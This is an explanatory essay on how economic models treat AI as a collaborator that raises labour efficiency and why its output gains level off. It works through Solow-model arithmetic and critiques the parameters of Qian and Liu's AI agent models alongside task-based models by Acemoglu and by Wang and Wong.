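# AI as a Collaborator in Models of the Economy, and Why Its Output Gains Level Off

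## Labour efficiency, output, and the difference between a higher level and faster growth

In many economic models of artificial intelligence (AI), people still do the work and AI makes them better at it. A translator with an AI assistant, for example, finishes more pages in an hour. In these models, total output usually rises to some multiple of what it would have been without AI and then stays at that multiple, so the economy ends up larger but growing no faster than before. In other models, machines can replace workers altogether, and in some of these, growth accelerates without limit.

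Forecasts differ just as widely. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's board, lists estimates ranging from a total productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to an extra 3.4 percentage points of productivity growth every year until 2040. The higher estimate includes other automation as well as AI. Much of the gap reflects real disagreement about the technology, but some of it arises because people often quote increases in the level of output alongside increases in its growth rate, which are different measures.

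### The production function and its parts

A production function is an equation that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual one for this subject is

Y = K^(s_K) × (E × L)^(1 − s_K)

Y is output, all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. K is capital, such as machines, buildings and software. L is hours of human work. E is labour efficiency, the amount of effective work done in one hour. If AI lets the translator do in an hour what used to take her 66 minutes, her E has risen by 10 per cent. Because E multiplies L, a rise in E has the same effect on output as an equal percentage rise in L, so economists call such technology labour-augmenting.

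The exponent s_K is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital when markets are competitive. With s_K = 0.4, 10 per cent more capital alone raises output by 3.9 per cent, and 10 per cent more effective labour alone raises it by 5.9 per cent. Raising both by 10 per cent raises output by 10 per cent, a property called constant returns to scale.

Two measures of productivity are used with the equation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses an example of trench-digging to show how much the two can differ. Alice's ten workers dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same mile with an excavator that costs as much as eight more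 employees. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but his TFP is the same because he spends as much on inputs in total. Carlos, with two workers and an excavator like Bob's, digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher than theirs.

Modellers have some choice over where AI enters the equation. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, counts it both as an addition to K and as a rise in TFP. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, note that even a better ordinary computer could be treated as twice as many old ones or as a longer day for its user. The collaborator models assume that AI enters through E. They express its effect as an output multiplier, which is output with AI divided by output without it, other things equal. If a country would have produced 100 without AI and produces 110 with it, the multiplier is 1.1.

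Economists also break work into tasks, the separate activities needed to produce an output. A book, for example, needs writing, editing, printing and delivery. The gain from speeding up one task depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, σ is the percentage by which the relative quantity of something rises when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives left and right shoes as a case where σ is zero, because extra left shoes are useless on their own. Doubling the amount of one of two equally important tasks raises output by 50 per cent if the tasks are perfect substitutes, by 41 per cent if σ is 1, by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so a task that improves slowly can become a weak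 link that holds back total output.

### The Solow model and its steady state

The production function describes a single year. To follow an economy through time, we also need to know where next year's capital comes from. The standard model for this is the growth model that the American economist Robert Solow published in the 1950s, which is simple enough to show in full with a round-number example.

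Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year with a capital stock of 300. People save 22.5 per cent of output, and firms turn the savings into 22.5 units of new capital. During the year, 5 per cent of the old stock, or 15 units, wears out. The stock therefore grows by 7.5 units, or 2.5 per cent. The population grows by 1 per cent and labour efficiency by 1.5 per cent, so effective labour, E × L, also grows by 2.5 per cent. With constant returns to scale, output grows at the same rate as the two inputs. The same growth rates apply the next year, so the economy is in a steady state, with output growing at 2.5 per cent a year and output per worker at 1.5 per cent, the growth rate of E.

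An economy that starts elsewhere drifts towards this path. Capital grows at the saving rate times Y/K, minus the rate at which it wears out. When capital is scarce relative to output, the savings are large compared with the existing stock and the stock grows quickly. But extra capital without extra workers adds less and less output, so K/Y rises and growth in capital slows. It stops slowing when the capital–output ratio reaches

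K/Y = saving rate ÷ (depreciation + population growth + efficiency growth) = 0.225 ÷ 0.075 = 3

If people began to save 30 per cent of their income, the ratio of capital to output would settle at 4, and output would end up about 21 per cent higher than on the old path. Output per worker would then go on growing at 1.5 per cent a year, as before. This is a level effect, meaning a lasting rise in the size of output after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, and in Solow's model only faster growth in labour efficiency, E, can produce one for output per worker.

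### One gain in efficiency, worked through

If AI raises everyone's efficiency by 10 per cent, once, in the steady-state economy, output immediately rises by 5.9 per cent (1.1^0.6 ≈ 1.059). The rise is less than 10 per cent because the effective workforce is 10 per cent larger but shares the same machines and buildings.

That shortage corrects itself. Output is now 105.9 and people still save 22.5 per cent of it, so new capital rises from 22.5 to 23.8 units. The capital stock grows by 2.9 per cent in the first year instead of 2.5, and it keeps growing faster than effective labour until the capital–output ratio, which fell from 3 to 2.83 when AI arrived, returns to 3. By then capital and output are both 10 per cent above their old paths.

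| Years after the gain | Output above its old path | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.68% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.64% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 1.59% |
| 30 | 8.9% | 1.54% |
| 50 | 9.6% | 1.52% |
| In the end | 10% | 1.5% |

Each year the gap between the capital–output ratio and its resting value shrinks by a fraction equal to (1 − s_K) × (depreciation + population growth + efficiency growth). Here that is 0.6 × 7.5 per cent, or 4.5 per cent a year, so the gap halves in about 15 years. With a capital share of one third, Trammell and Korinek's rough historical figure for rich countries, the immediate gain would be 6.6 per cent and the half-life about 14 years. If the capital share stays at 0.4 but depreciation is 10 per cent, the gap halves in roughly nine years.

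Fifteen years is probably too slow a forecast, because Solow's model assumes that savers put aside a fixed fraction of income, whereas real investors respond to better returns. *How can AI affect monetary policy?* (2026), a speech from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, describes a simulation in which productivity growth rises for a while and then stops. The level of output is permanently higher, as in Solow's model, but investment jumps above its new long-run path almost at once. When people in the simulation learn of the gain a year ahead, investment and consumption rise before productivity does. The bank raises the possibility that the American boom in AI investment is an example of this.

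The production function above assumes an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1. Most estimates are lower, and Jones and Tonetti cite one of 0.4 to 0.5, but the difference matters little here. The eventual 10 per cent gain requires only constant returns to scale, and the speed of the catch-up near the steady state depends on the capital share whatever the elasticity. The result could change if the elasticity stayed above 1, because capital could then replace workers well enough to drive growth on its own.

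The slow arrival of capital also explains why statements about AI and "productivity" can differ widely without contradicting each other. In this economy, TFP rises by 5.9 per cent on the first day and stays there, while labour productivity eventually rises by 10 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* calculates growth in labour productivity as growth in TFP, plus the capital share times growth in capital per hour, plus a term for the changing skills of the workforce. Even when firms buy machines because AI has made workers more effective, those machines count as a contribution of capital.

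Once capital has caught up, the gain in labour productivity is about 1 ÷ (1 − s_K) times the gain in TFP, which is 1.5 times when the capital share s_K is one third and 1.67 times when it is 0.4. The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, which is close to that ratio. The ratio is high for a ten-year horizon. If labour efficiency rose by 10 per cent evenly over a decade and the saving rate stayed fixed, output would be only about 6.7 per cent higher at the end and TFP 5.9 per cent higher, a ratio of little more than 1.1. Reaching 1.5 in ten years would require investors to respond much faster than they do in the Solow model.

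### What compounding would need

Even a very large gain in labour efficiency raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose AI made every worker ten times as efficient overnight. Output would roughly quadruple at once, and output per worker would then grow at about 10 per cent a year at first, as firms built capital to match the more efficient workforce. That growth would slow to about 4 per cent after ten years, 2.2 per cent after thirty, and eventually 1.5 per cent, its rate before the change. Someone who looked only at the first decade would conclude that the growth rate had risen permanently.

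Growth can be permanently higher only if E permanently rises faster. The 2023 version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, puts the growth of labour-augmenting technology in the developed world at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. To add one percentage point to that rate, AI would have to make workers about 10 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been after ten years, 63 per cent after fifty, and 2.7 times as efficient after a century. Trammell and Korinek also show that adding capital per worker cannot sustain growth by itself when σ between capital and labour is below 1, because output can never exceed what the effective workforce allows.

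US evidence gives little sign that any single technology has had a growth effect. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, US growth has held at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a longer version of the argument, in which Jones finds that electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet apparently did not change the long-run rate. The post reasonably suggests that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. On that reading, steady growth is a series of level effects, each arriving as the last one fades, and AI would be the next.

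Lane thinks AI may be different in kind because it could make innovation more productive, as well as the production of goods, and so change the rate at which productive capacity grows. Whether it does so permanently depends on whether better research keeps making further research more productive. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models both possibilities. In one case, a constant level of AI effectiveness is enough to sustain growth, and more effective AI permanently raises the growth rate. In another, growth lasts only if AI effectiveness or research input keeps rising. Even a real increase in the growth rate can be hard to notice. In the calibration that Jones and Tonetti base on past automation, growth accelerates, reaching 2.5 per cent by 2075.

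Some forecasts give AI's total effect over a period, and others give its effect per year. Lane quotes Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI adds at most 0.66 per cent to TFP in total over ten years, and an estimate by Philippe Aghion and a co-author of 0.68 percentage points a year. The second is about ten times larger, because 0.68 points a year compounds to 7 per cent over the decade. Neither is a forecast of growth in year eleven.

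### Three outcomes that people call a plateau

"Levelling off" sometimes means that the output multiplier has reached a ceiling, so output with AI is a fixed multiple of output without it. In the simplest collaborator models, this happens because AI capability follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the top. The economy keeps growing at the same rate as it would without AI, but from a higher level.

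Forecasters who say the gains level off more often mean that growth has returned to trend. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI lifts growth for ten years, and from 2036 the rate returns to its historical 2.07 per cent. In Solow's model, growth returns to trend when the multiplier reaches its ceiling, because the trend without AI never changes. In reality that trend may change, so the two need not coincide. Norges Bank points out that productivity growth has more than halved in many countries over 25 years, and suggests that AI could be one of several innovations needed just to bring it back towards normal. If growth would have fallen to 1 per cent without AI but stays at 2 per cent with it, a chart of growth would show no change, yet after thirty years the multiplier would be 1.34 and still rising.

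Growth can also drop below its old trend. A single efficiency gain cannot cause that in Solow's model, where the growth of output per worker approaches 1.5 per cent from above and stays there; the growth of E has to slow. This could happen in task models. According to the summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's work at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, TFP growth may slow even as automation advances, because automation spreads capital thin and people still have to do the tasks that improve slowly. Such an economy may still be gaining from AI. If growth falls from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent with AI and would have fallen to 1 per cent without it, the multiplier keeps rising while growth slows.

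## A simple model of AI as a collaborator and the ceiling on its output gain

*Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025) presents one of the simplest models in which AI makes workers more productive and the gain then levels off. The model has five versions. The first describes people working alone, the next two add AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) as helpers, and the last two let the agents produce goods themselves. The main result for the helper version is that AI raises output by 23.4 per cent over twenty years. Recomputing that figure with a calculator shows that nearly all of the gain is already there in year 0.

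### People alone, then people with AI

Model 1 is the economy without AI:

Y = φ0 × N^α × R^(1 − α)

N is the number of workers and R is the total stock of resources, for which Qian and Liu use the capital stock. The constant φ0 sets the general level of efficiency. Here α is the exponent on labour, so the capital share s_K is 1 − α (many textbooks use α for capital instead). Qian and Liu's figure for α in China is 0.586, which gives a capital share of 0.414. In Model 1, workers, resources and efficiency never change, so output is the same every year.

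Model 2 divides the fixed resources between people, who get R_H, and AI, which gets R_A. People now have less to work with, but AI raises what they produce:

Y(t) = φ0 × N^α × R_H^(1 − α) × [1 + γ × (R_A/R_H)^β × (1 + δ × s(t))^β]

The part before the square bracket is human output with the smaller stock of resources. The bracket is the boost from AI. Its size depends mainly on γ, the proportional gain people would get if AI had as many effective resources as they do. The exponent β controls how fast the boost grows as AI's resources increase relative to people's. At β = 0.35, doubling the ratio makes the boost 27 per cent larger.

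AI capability is s(t), an index that runs from 0 to 1, and δ is how much better a mature AI uses its resources than a brand-new one. The index follows a logistic curve, also known as an S-curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Capability reaches half its final level in year t0, and k sets how steep the curve is. With Qian and Liu's values, k = 0.38 and t0 = 5, capability is 13 per cent of its final level in year 0, 50 per cent in year 5 and 87 per cent in year 10.

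### A jump followed by a small climb

The baseline gives AI 15 per cent of resources and sets γ at 0.55, β at 0.35 and δ at 0.20. People keep 85 per cent of the resources, which lowers their output by 6.5 per cent, since 0.85^0.414 is 0.935. The ratio of AI's resources to people's is 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and 0.176^0.35 is 0.545. Multiplying by γ gives a boost of 30 per cent before AI capability has improved at all. Capability then raises that boost to 30.2 per cent in year 0 and 31.9 per cent in year 20. The net gain is the boost less the cost to people of losing resources:

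| Year | Capability, s(t) | Output above Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 21.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 23.1% |
| 20 | 0.997 | 23.4% |

Two decades of AI progress therefore add about 1.6 percentage points, or less than 0.1 per cent a year. The other 21.8 points come from comparing an economy without AI to one that has already moved 15 per cent of its capital to AI and has all of it working. Model 2 leaves out the period in which firms buy AI and learn to use it.

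In their simulation equations, Qian and Liu swap the exponents by mistake, putting 1 − α on workers and α on resources. With those exponents, Model 1's output would be about 69 trillion dollars. The 9.03 trillion they report follows from the original equation, so the mistake did not affect their results.

### Three reasons for a limit

In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, a follow-up on China and the United States, Qian and Liu (2025) explain why output in Model 2 levels off. They say growth depends mainly on AI making human labour more efficient. But three other features of the equation could each limit the gain: the cap on capability, diminishing returns to AI's resources, and the fixed total of resources. Changing one feature at a time separates their effects.

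| Change to Model 2 | Gain in year 0 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 21.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| AI's use of resources improves by 10% a year without limit | 21.5% | 48% | 142% |
| AI's resources grow by 5% a year and people keep theirs | 21.8% | 36% | 64% |
| No diminishing returns (β = 1) | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Output flattens over time only because capability is capped, since s(t) is the only term in the equation that changes from year to year. Without the cap, the gain keeps growing even though AI still only helps people, resources are still fixed and returns still diminish. In that case the growth rate of output rises towards 3.4 per cent a year, which is 10 per cent scaled down by β. Qian and Liu write in the follow-up that the simulation confirms a period of saturation, but they assumed the plateau by choosing a logistic curve.

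Capability would also have to improve greatly to raise the plateau much. For output to double at the baseline shares, a mature AI would have to use its resources about 45 times as well as a new one, while Qian and Liu assume 1.2 times.

Diminishing returns (β below 1) make the gain at the plateau much larger than it would be with β = 1, because AI has far fewer resources than people, and a fraction such as 0.176 shrinks as its exponent rises. But they also limit the benefit of moving ever more resources to AI. With β = 1, output would keep rising as AI's share grew, reaching 2.7 times the Model 1 level when AI had 90 per cent of resources and increasing further beyond that.

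The size of the gain depends on the fixed total. If capital caught up with the higher output, as it does in Solow's model, and AI's share stayed at 15 per cent, the gain would still level off, but at about 43 per cent above the old path instead of 23 per cent. Growth would rise permanently only if AI's resources kept growing faster than people's, as in the third row of the table. Something like this is happening now in one kind of capital. China's AI computing capacity rose by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026). Computing equipment is only a small part of a country's capital, so R_A is not necessarily growing at that rate, but the increase makes a fixed allocation an odd description of the present.

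### How much to give to AI

Because AI's resources come out of people's, there is a best split. The first resources given to AI bring a large boost and little loss to people. As AI's share grows, each further transfer brings a smaller boost and a larger loss. Qian and Liu find that output is highest when people keep 76 per cent of resources and AI gets 24 per cent. The recomputed optimum matches this split for a mature AI, but gives people 78 per cent if AI's capability is still near zero.

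Reaching the optimal share of 24 per cent adds little, though, since the gain there is 24.2 per cent, less than one percentage point above the baseline. Even small shares produce surprisingly large gains: a mature AI with 5 per cent of resources raises output by 18.4 per cent, with 1 per cent by 11.3 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent by 5.2 per cent. The last figure is hard to believe for any real technology, and arises because the power function is infinitely steep at zero.

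A best split also requires β to be smaller than the capital share, 0.414. If β were larger, the equation would give unlimited output as people's share of resources fell to zero, even though AI in this model can only assist people. Qian and Liu's β of 0.35 is not far below that limit.

### Where the numbers come from

The value of γ, which determines most of the gain, comes from a single experiment. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The 45 in the treatment group could use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Among the 35 in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a fall of 55.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 21 to 89 per cent. The researchers worked at Microsoft, GitHub and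 MIT, although Qian and Liu describe the experiment as Google's.

Cutting the time for a task by 55.8 per cent, from 161 minutes to 71, raises output per hour by about 126 per cent, not 55 per cent. Larger studies in more realistic settings have found smaller effects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in which 96 engineers had to add a logging service to existing code, and those with AI features took about 21 per cent less time. It also cites a pooled analysis of three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which Copilot raised the number of completed code changes by 26 per cent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that every extension of the Copilot result to a broader population has found a smaller effect.

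| γ | Basis | Gain in year 0 | Gain in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Time saved by Google engineers (Paradis and colleagues) | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.26 | Extra code changes in the three field experiments | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.55 | Time saved by freelancers, as in the baseline | 21.8% | 23.4% |
| 1.26 | Extra output per hour in the freelancers' trial (Peng and colleagues) | 58% | 62% |

Below about 0.12, giving AI 15 per cent of resources would lower output. None of these numbers exactly measures γ, the gain across a whole economy if AI had as much capital as people. They all come from tools of 2024 or earlier and concern programming, one of the activities that AI helps most.

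β has a stranger origin. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimates that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. Qian and Liu set β at 0.35, the midpoint of that range, to reflect the strength of the trend. But a growth rate of 0.35 per cent a year is not an exponent of 0.35. Since a higher β means a smaller gain at this split of resources, McKinsey's optimistic end, read as β = 0.6, would lower the year-20 gain to 13.8 per cent, and the pessimistic end would raise it to 37.5 per cent. Taken directly, 0.35 per cent a year compounds to 7.2 per cent over twenty years. After its initial jump, Model 2 grows more slowly than even the bottom of McKinsey's range.

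The 15 per cent share for AI comes from *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024), which reports that 15 per cent of Chinese firms had adopted generative AI. But a firm that has adopted AI has not turned all its capital over to it. Fifteen per cent of the capital stock that Qian and Liu use would be about 15 trillion dollars, whereas Yan puts China's core AI industry at about 80 billion dollars. Qian and Liu set AI's share at 5 per cent for Model 4 and at 10 per cent for one of the fitting steps.

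### Does capability follow an S-curve?

Qian and Liu took k from the spread of the internet in China between 2001 and 2011. With that value, capability takes 11 to 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level. Generative AI has spread faster. According to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), 42.8 per cent of people in China used it at the end of 2025, up from 17.6 per cent a year earlier. By June 2026, the share had passed 50 per cent and the number of users 700 million, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). A logistic curve through those points has a k of about 1. A steeper curve would change little in Model 2, because the full rise in capability is worth less than two points. The larger problem is that these figures count users, while s(t) is meant to measure the quality of the technology.

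Direct measurements of AI capability have so far looked more like exponential growth. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates each leading AI's "time horizon", which is the amount of human working time needed for software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the steady exponential rise continued through 2025. The original estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the pace since 2024 has been much faster.

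Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau is coming. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's data on the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that it had passed its midpoint in June 2025. They also suggest why an S-curve might look exponential for years. If overall capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, a new one can start growing quickly as an older one flattens, and the total keeps rising until new technologies stop arriving. In their account, the basic language models were levelling off when training them to reason step by step raised capability again.

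The argument about successive breakthroughs is plausible, but the fitted date has not held up well. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, so a midpoint in June 2025 implies that time horizons could at most double from there. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data up to Claude Mythos, a model added in May 2026, and do not dispute the exponential trend. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, horizons would nearly have tripled between June 2025 and May 2026. Their reanalysis does weaken a simple reading of the curve, because going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

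A growing time horizon does not by itself refute Model 2, because AI that can handle longer tasks need not use capital proportionally better. But it does make a cap of 20 per cent look arbitrary. Qian and Liu chose that value after reading McKinsey's estimates of efficiency gains in business functions, such as 30 to 45 per cent in customer operations and 3 to 5 per cent in sales. Those are estimates of what AI could do for a department, not of how far AI itself will improve.

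### Networks, and AI as a producer

Model 3 adds the idea that AI agents become more useful when they can exchange information with each other. It multiplies Model 2's output by

1 + η × (A(t)/N)²

where A(t) is the number of agents. The square comes from Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* tests the law on two social networks and lists rivals in which value grows in proportion to users, or as n log n, or as 2^n. Agents start at 149.5 million and increase by 5 million a year, so the ratio of agents to China's 770 million workers rises from 0.19 to 0.32 over twenty years.

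Network effects add only 0.15 per cent to output at first and 0.40 per cent by year 20. Qian and Liu say they used η = 0.07, but that would give 0.26 to 0.71 per cent, and their results fit η = 0.04. They took 0.07 from a study of LinkedIn, where it was a regression coefficient for the company's income, and there is no clear reason why it should apply to a national economy.

The number of agents in the model is a number of people. China Daily (2024) reported 230 million users of generative AI in China in June 2024, and Qian and Liu multiplied that by 65 per cent, the share of respondents in a McKinsey survey whose organisations regularly used it. The same calculation for June 2026 gives more than 450 million. Adding 5 million agents a year, the model would take about 60 years to reach that number. Even then, the network gain would be only 2.4 per cent with η = 0.07.

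In Model 4, AI no longer helps people. It produces goods itself, with its own share ω of the resources, and its output adds to theirs:

Y(t) = φ_H × N^α × [(1 − ω)R]^(1 − α) + φ_A × A(t)^α × [ωR(1 + δ × s(t))]^(1 − α)

Because the two outputs are added together, AI is a perfect substitute for people, and no human task limits its output. Agents now enter the equation the same way workers do, and their number rises every year, so output keeps rising after capability reaches its cap. Model 5 is Model 4 with the network multiplier applied to AI's part.

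Output can rise without limit while its growth rate keeps falling. Adding five million agents a year increases their number by a smaller percentage each year, and AI's output rises by only 0.59 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in agents. With 15 per cent of resources going to AI, total output grows by about 0.7 per cent a year in year 20 and 0.3 per cent in year 100. For AI to raise growth permanently, the number of agents would have to grow at a steady percentage rate. At 10 per cent a year, for example, AI's output would eventually grow by 5.7 per cent a year.

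Qian and Liu stress that Model 4 far outperforms Model 2. With the same 15 per cent share, its output is 88 per cent above Model 1 at the start and 129 per cent above it after twenty years. But the comparison depends on φ_A, the efficiency of AI, which they set at 481 against 90 for people. They first chose φ_H so that people alone could account for China's GDP in 2010. They then computed what people would have produced in 2019 with that efficiency and credited the rest of that year's GDP to AI agents. The part credited to AI is about 40 per cent of GDP, three years before ChatGPT came out. This method therefore attributes nine years of gains from better education, management and ordinary technology to AI. If AI were only as efficient as people, Model 4 would give a gain of 18.9 per cent in year 20, less than Model 2's 23.4, and would overtake Model 2 only in about year 36.

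Qian and Liu report strong increasing returns in Model 5. The square in the network term allows increasing returns, but its coefficient is very small. Agents would have to outnumber workers by nearly two to one before 1 per cent more agents raised AI's output by more than 1 per cent, and at the baseline pace that is more than 260 years away.

### China and the United States

The follow-up study applies the five models to the United States and China. The United States has fewer workers (159 million) and less capital ($69 trillion against China's $100 trillion), but a much higher φ_H (532 against 90). Without AI, it produces about 1.75 times as much as China. In Model 2, the US output gain from AI rises from 22.3 to 23.6 per cent over the twenty years, and China's rises from 21.8 to 23.4 per cent.

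Qian and Liu attribute the American lead to better computing infrastructure and more effective collaboration with AI, but their parameters include neither. Both countries have the same γ, β, δ and AI share. The United States starts further up the S-curve because they date the midpoint of its curve to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and China's to the release of DeepSeek in January 2025. This explains part of the early lead. The lasting difference of 0.2 points comes entirely from America's slightly higher labour share, which makes the loss of capital less harmful to its workers. Qian and Liu also give the United States a slower curve (k = 0.30) because fewer firms there use generative AI. The evidence is a survey of 1,600 decision makers by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, in which 83 per cent of Chinese and 65 per cent of American respondents reported using it, according to Global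 Times.

Model 4 gives China more room to catch up because China has more agents than the United States and adds more each year. With the published parameters and a 15 per cent AI share in both countries, Chinese output rises from just under nine-tenths of the American level to about 97 per cent in twenty years. Qian and Liu then consider two changes in China's favour. They let the number of agents China adds each year rise from 5 to 6 million, citing growth in installations of industrial robots, and they let its φ_A rise from 483 towards the American 688 as Chinese models close the gap on benchmarks. The second change has by far the larger effect, multiplying what China's agents produce by 1.42, which is enough to put China ahead at that AI share. The American φ_A stays fixed at 688, so AI in the United States improves only through the capped S-curve while Chinese AI gains on American AI.

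## Other ways economists model AI as a complement to workers

Qian and Liu's helper models treat all work as a single activity, and AI improves along a curve chosen in advance. Other economists also keep people in production but model which tasks AI speeds up, whether firms keep the workers AI learns from, and whether people stay skilled while AI helps them. These details change where the output gain levels off and who receives it. According to *Tasks at Work* (2026), early research on wage inequality assumed that every technology simply makes workers or machines more productive. This assumption drove some of its major conclusions, including that technology favouring skilled workers always raises the real wages of low-skilled workers as well.

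### Faster work at a lower price

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) describes an economy in which people do some tasks and machines do others. AI can take over a human task, help people with it, improve a task that machines already do, or create new work. Acemoglu calls helping people with a task "task complementarity", which covers AI that lets people get more done in an hour and AI that makes their tools cheaper.

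Help of this kind lowers the price of the work it makes easier. If translators finish 20 per cent more pages an hour at the same wage, the cost of a page falls by about 17 per cent. With σ at 0.5, customers order only 9.5 per cent more pages, so translation takes about 9 per cent fewer hours. Some translators have to move to other jobs, which holds down wages in those jobs.

For the whole economy, with the amount of capital unchanged, a small gain in labour efficiency affects wages as follows:

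growth in wages = (1 − s_K ÷ σ) × growth in labour efficiency

Acemoglu uses a σ of about 0.5 and a capital share of about 0.4. With these values, if AI makes every worker 10 per cent more efficient, output rises by about 6 per cent, wages by 2 per cent and the return on capital by 12 per cent. The owners of machines receive most of the extra output because a more efficient workforce needs more of what the machines produce, even though the machines have not improved. With σ below 0.4, wages would fall.

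This result applies to the early years. The higher return leads investors to build more capital, and by the time the return is back to normal, wages have risen by the full 10 per cent. As in the Solow example, this adjustment can take much of a working life, and afterwards output is higher but grows no faster than before.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu leaves out AI that improves tasks machines already do, such as detecting credit card fraud. In the same equations, making machines 10 per cent more productive raises output by 4 per cent but wages by 8 per cent, because human work becomes the scarcer input. A pessimistic conclusion about wages therefore depends on whether AI improves the human or the machine side of production.

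### AI that learns from the people it replaces

In Acemoglu's account, the amount of help that AI gives comes from outside the model. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, make it depend on employment. Their AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work, and its capability changes at the rate

growth of AI capability = μ × H − δ

H is the share of people employed, μ is the speed of learning, and δ is the rate at which errors and ageing reduce capability. More capable AI makes workers more productive, but it also gives firms more frequent chances to replace them. A firm replaces a worker if running the job with AI alone is worth more than the job's combined value to the firm and the worker.

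The model has three possible long-run outcomes. If AI learns more slowly than its capability decays, even at normal employment, that capability falls to zero and the labour market returns to its old state. If learning is faster than decay and replacing workers is unprofitable, people keep their jobs, AI keeps learning from them, and productivity grows indefinitely, by nearly 15 per cent a year with Wang and Wong's parameters. In the third case, which they call "some AI", firms replace workers and capability reaches a limit.

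Calibrated to American data, the model has only the "some AI" outcome. Employment falls by 23 per cent, from 95 to 73 per cent of the workforce, with about half of the fall in the first five years. Those still in work are 4.7 times as productive as they were when AI arrived, but because there are fewer of them, their combined output is about 3.6 times as large.

Growth stops because firms replace more workers as AI becomes more capable, which leaves AI with fewer workers to learn from. When employment has fallen to δ ÷ μ (0.462 ÷ 0.632, or 73 per cent), learning only just makes up for decay. This employment level doesn't depend on how easily workers can be replaced. If jobs were half as exposed to replacement and nothing else changed, AI would end up twice as capable and workers slightly more than twice as productive, but employment would still be 73 per cent.

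Both rates are weakly supported. For δ, Wang and Wong assume that AI loses half its value every 18 months, in line with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve rapidly. For μ, they start from 0.001, a common step size in training neural networks, apply it to every hour of a 2,000-hour working year, and multiply by the 30 per cent of workers who use AI. That share comes from surveys whose estimates range from 20 to 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, capability would decay faster than it grew and the economy would end up with no AI. At 40 per cent, employment would fall by 42 per cent.

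Whether growth ever stops depends on another doubtful number, the cost of using AI in place of a worker. Wang and Wong set it at 0.43 per cent of what the job produces, based on American firms' spending on generative AI relative to their sales. That ratio reflects how little firms spent on AI in 2023 and 2024, not the cost of doing a whole job with it. In the version of the model with a constant rate of job-finding, if the cost were above about 84 per cent, firms would keep their workers and growth would continue without limit. Just below that level, the outcome depends on what firms expect. If they expect fast growth, they keep their workers, AI learns from those workers, and the growth follows.

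One of the checks Wang and Wong offer in support of the calibration also fails. They report that productivity grows by 7.08 per cent over the first ten years, close to a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7 per cent. But in their simulation productivity grows by 7.08 per cent a year, roughly doubling over the decade, whereas the Goldman Sachs figure is the total for the decade.

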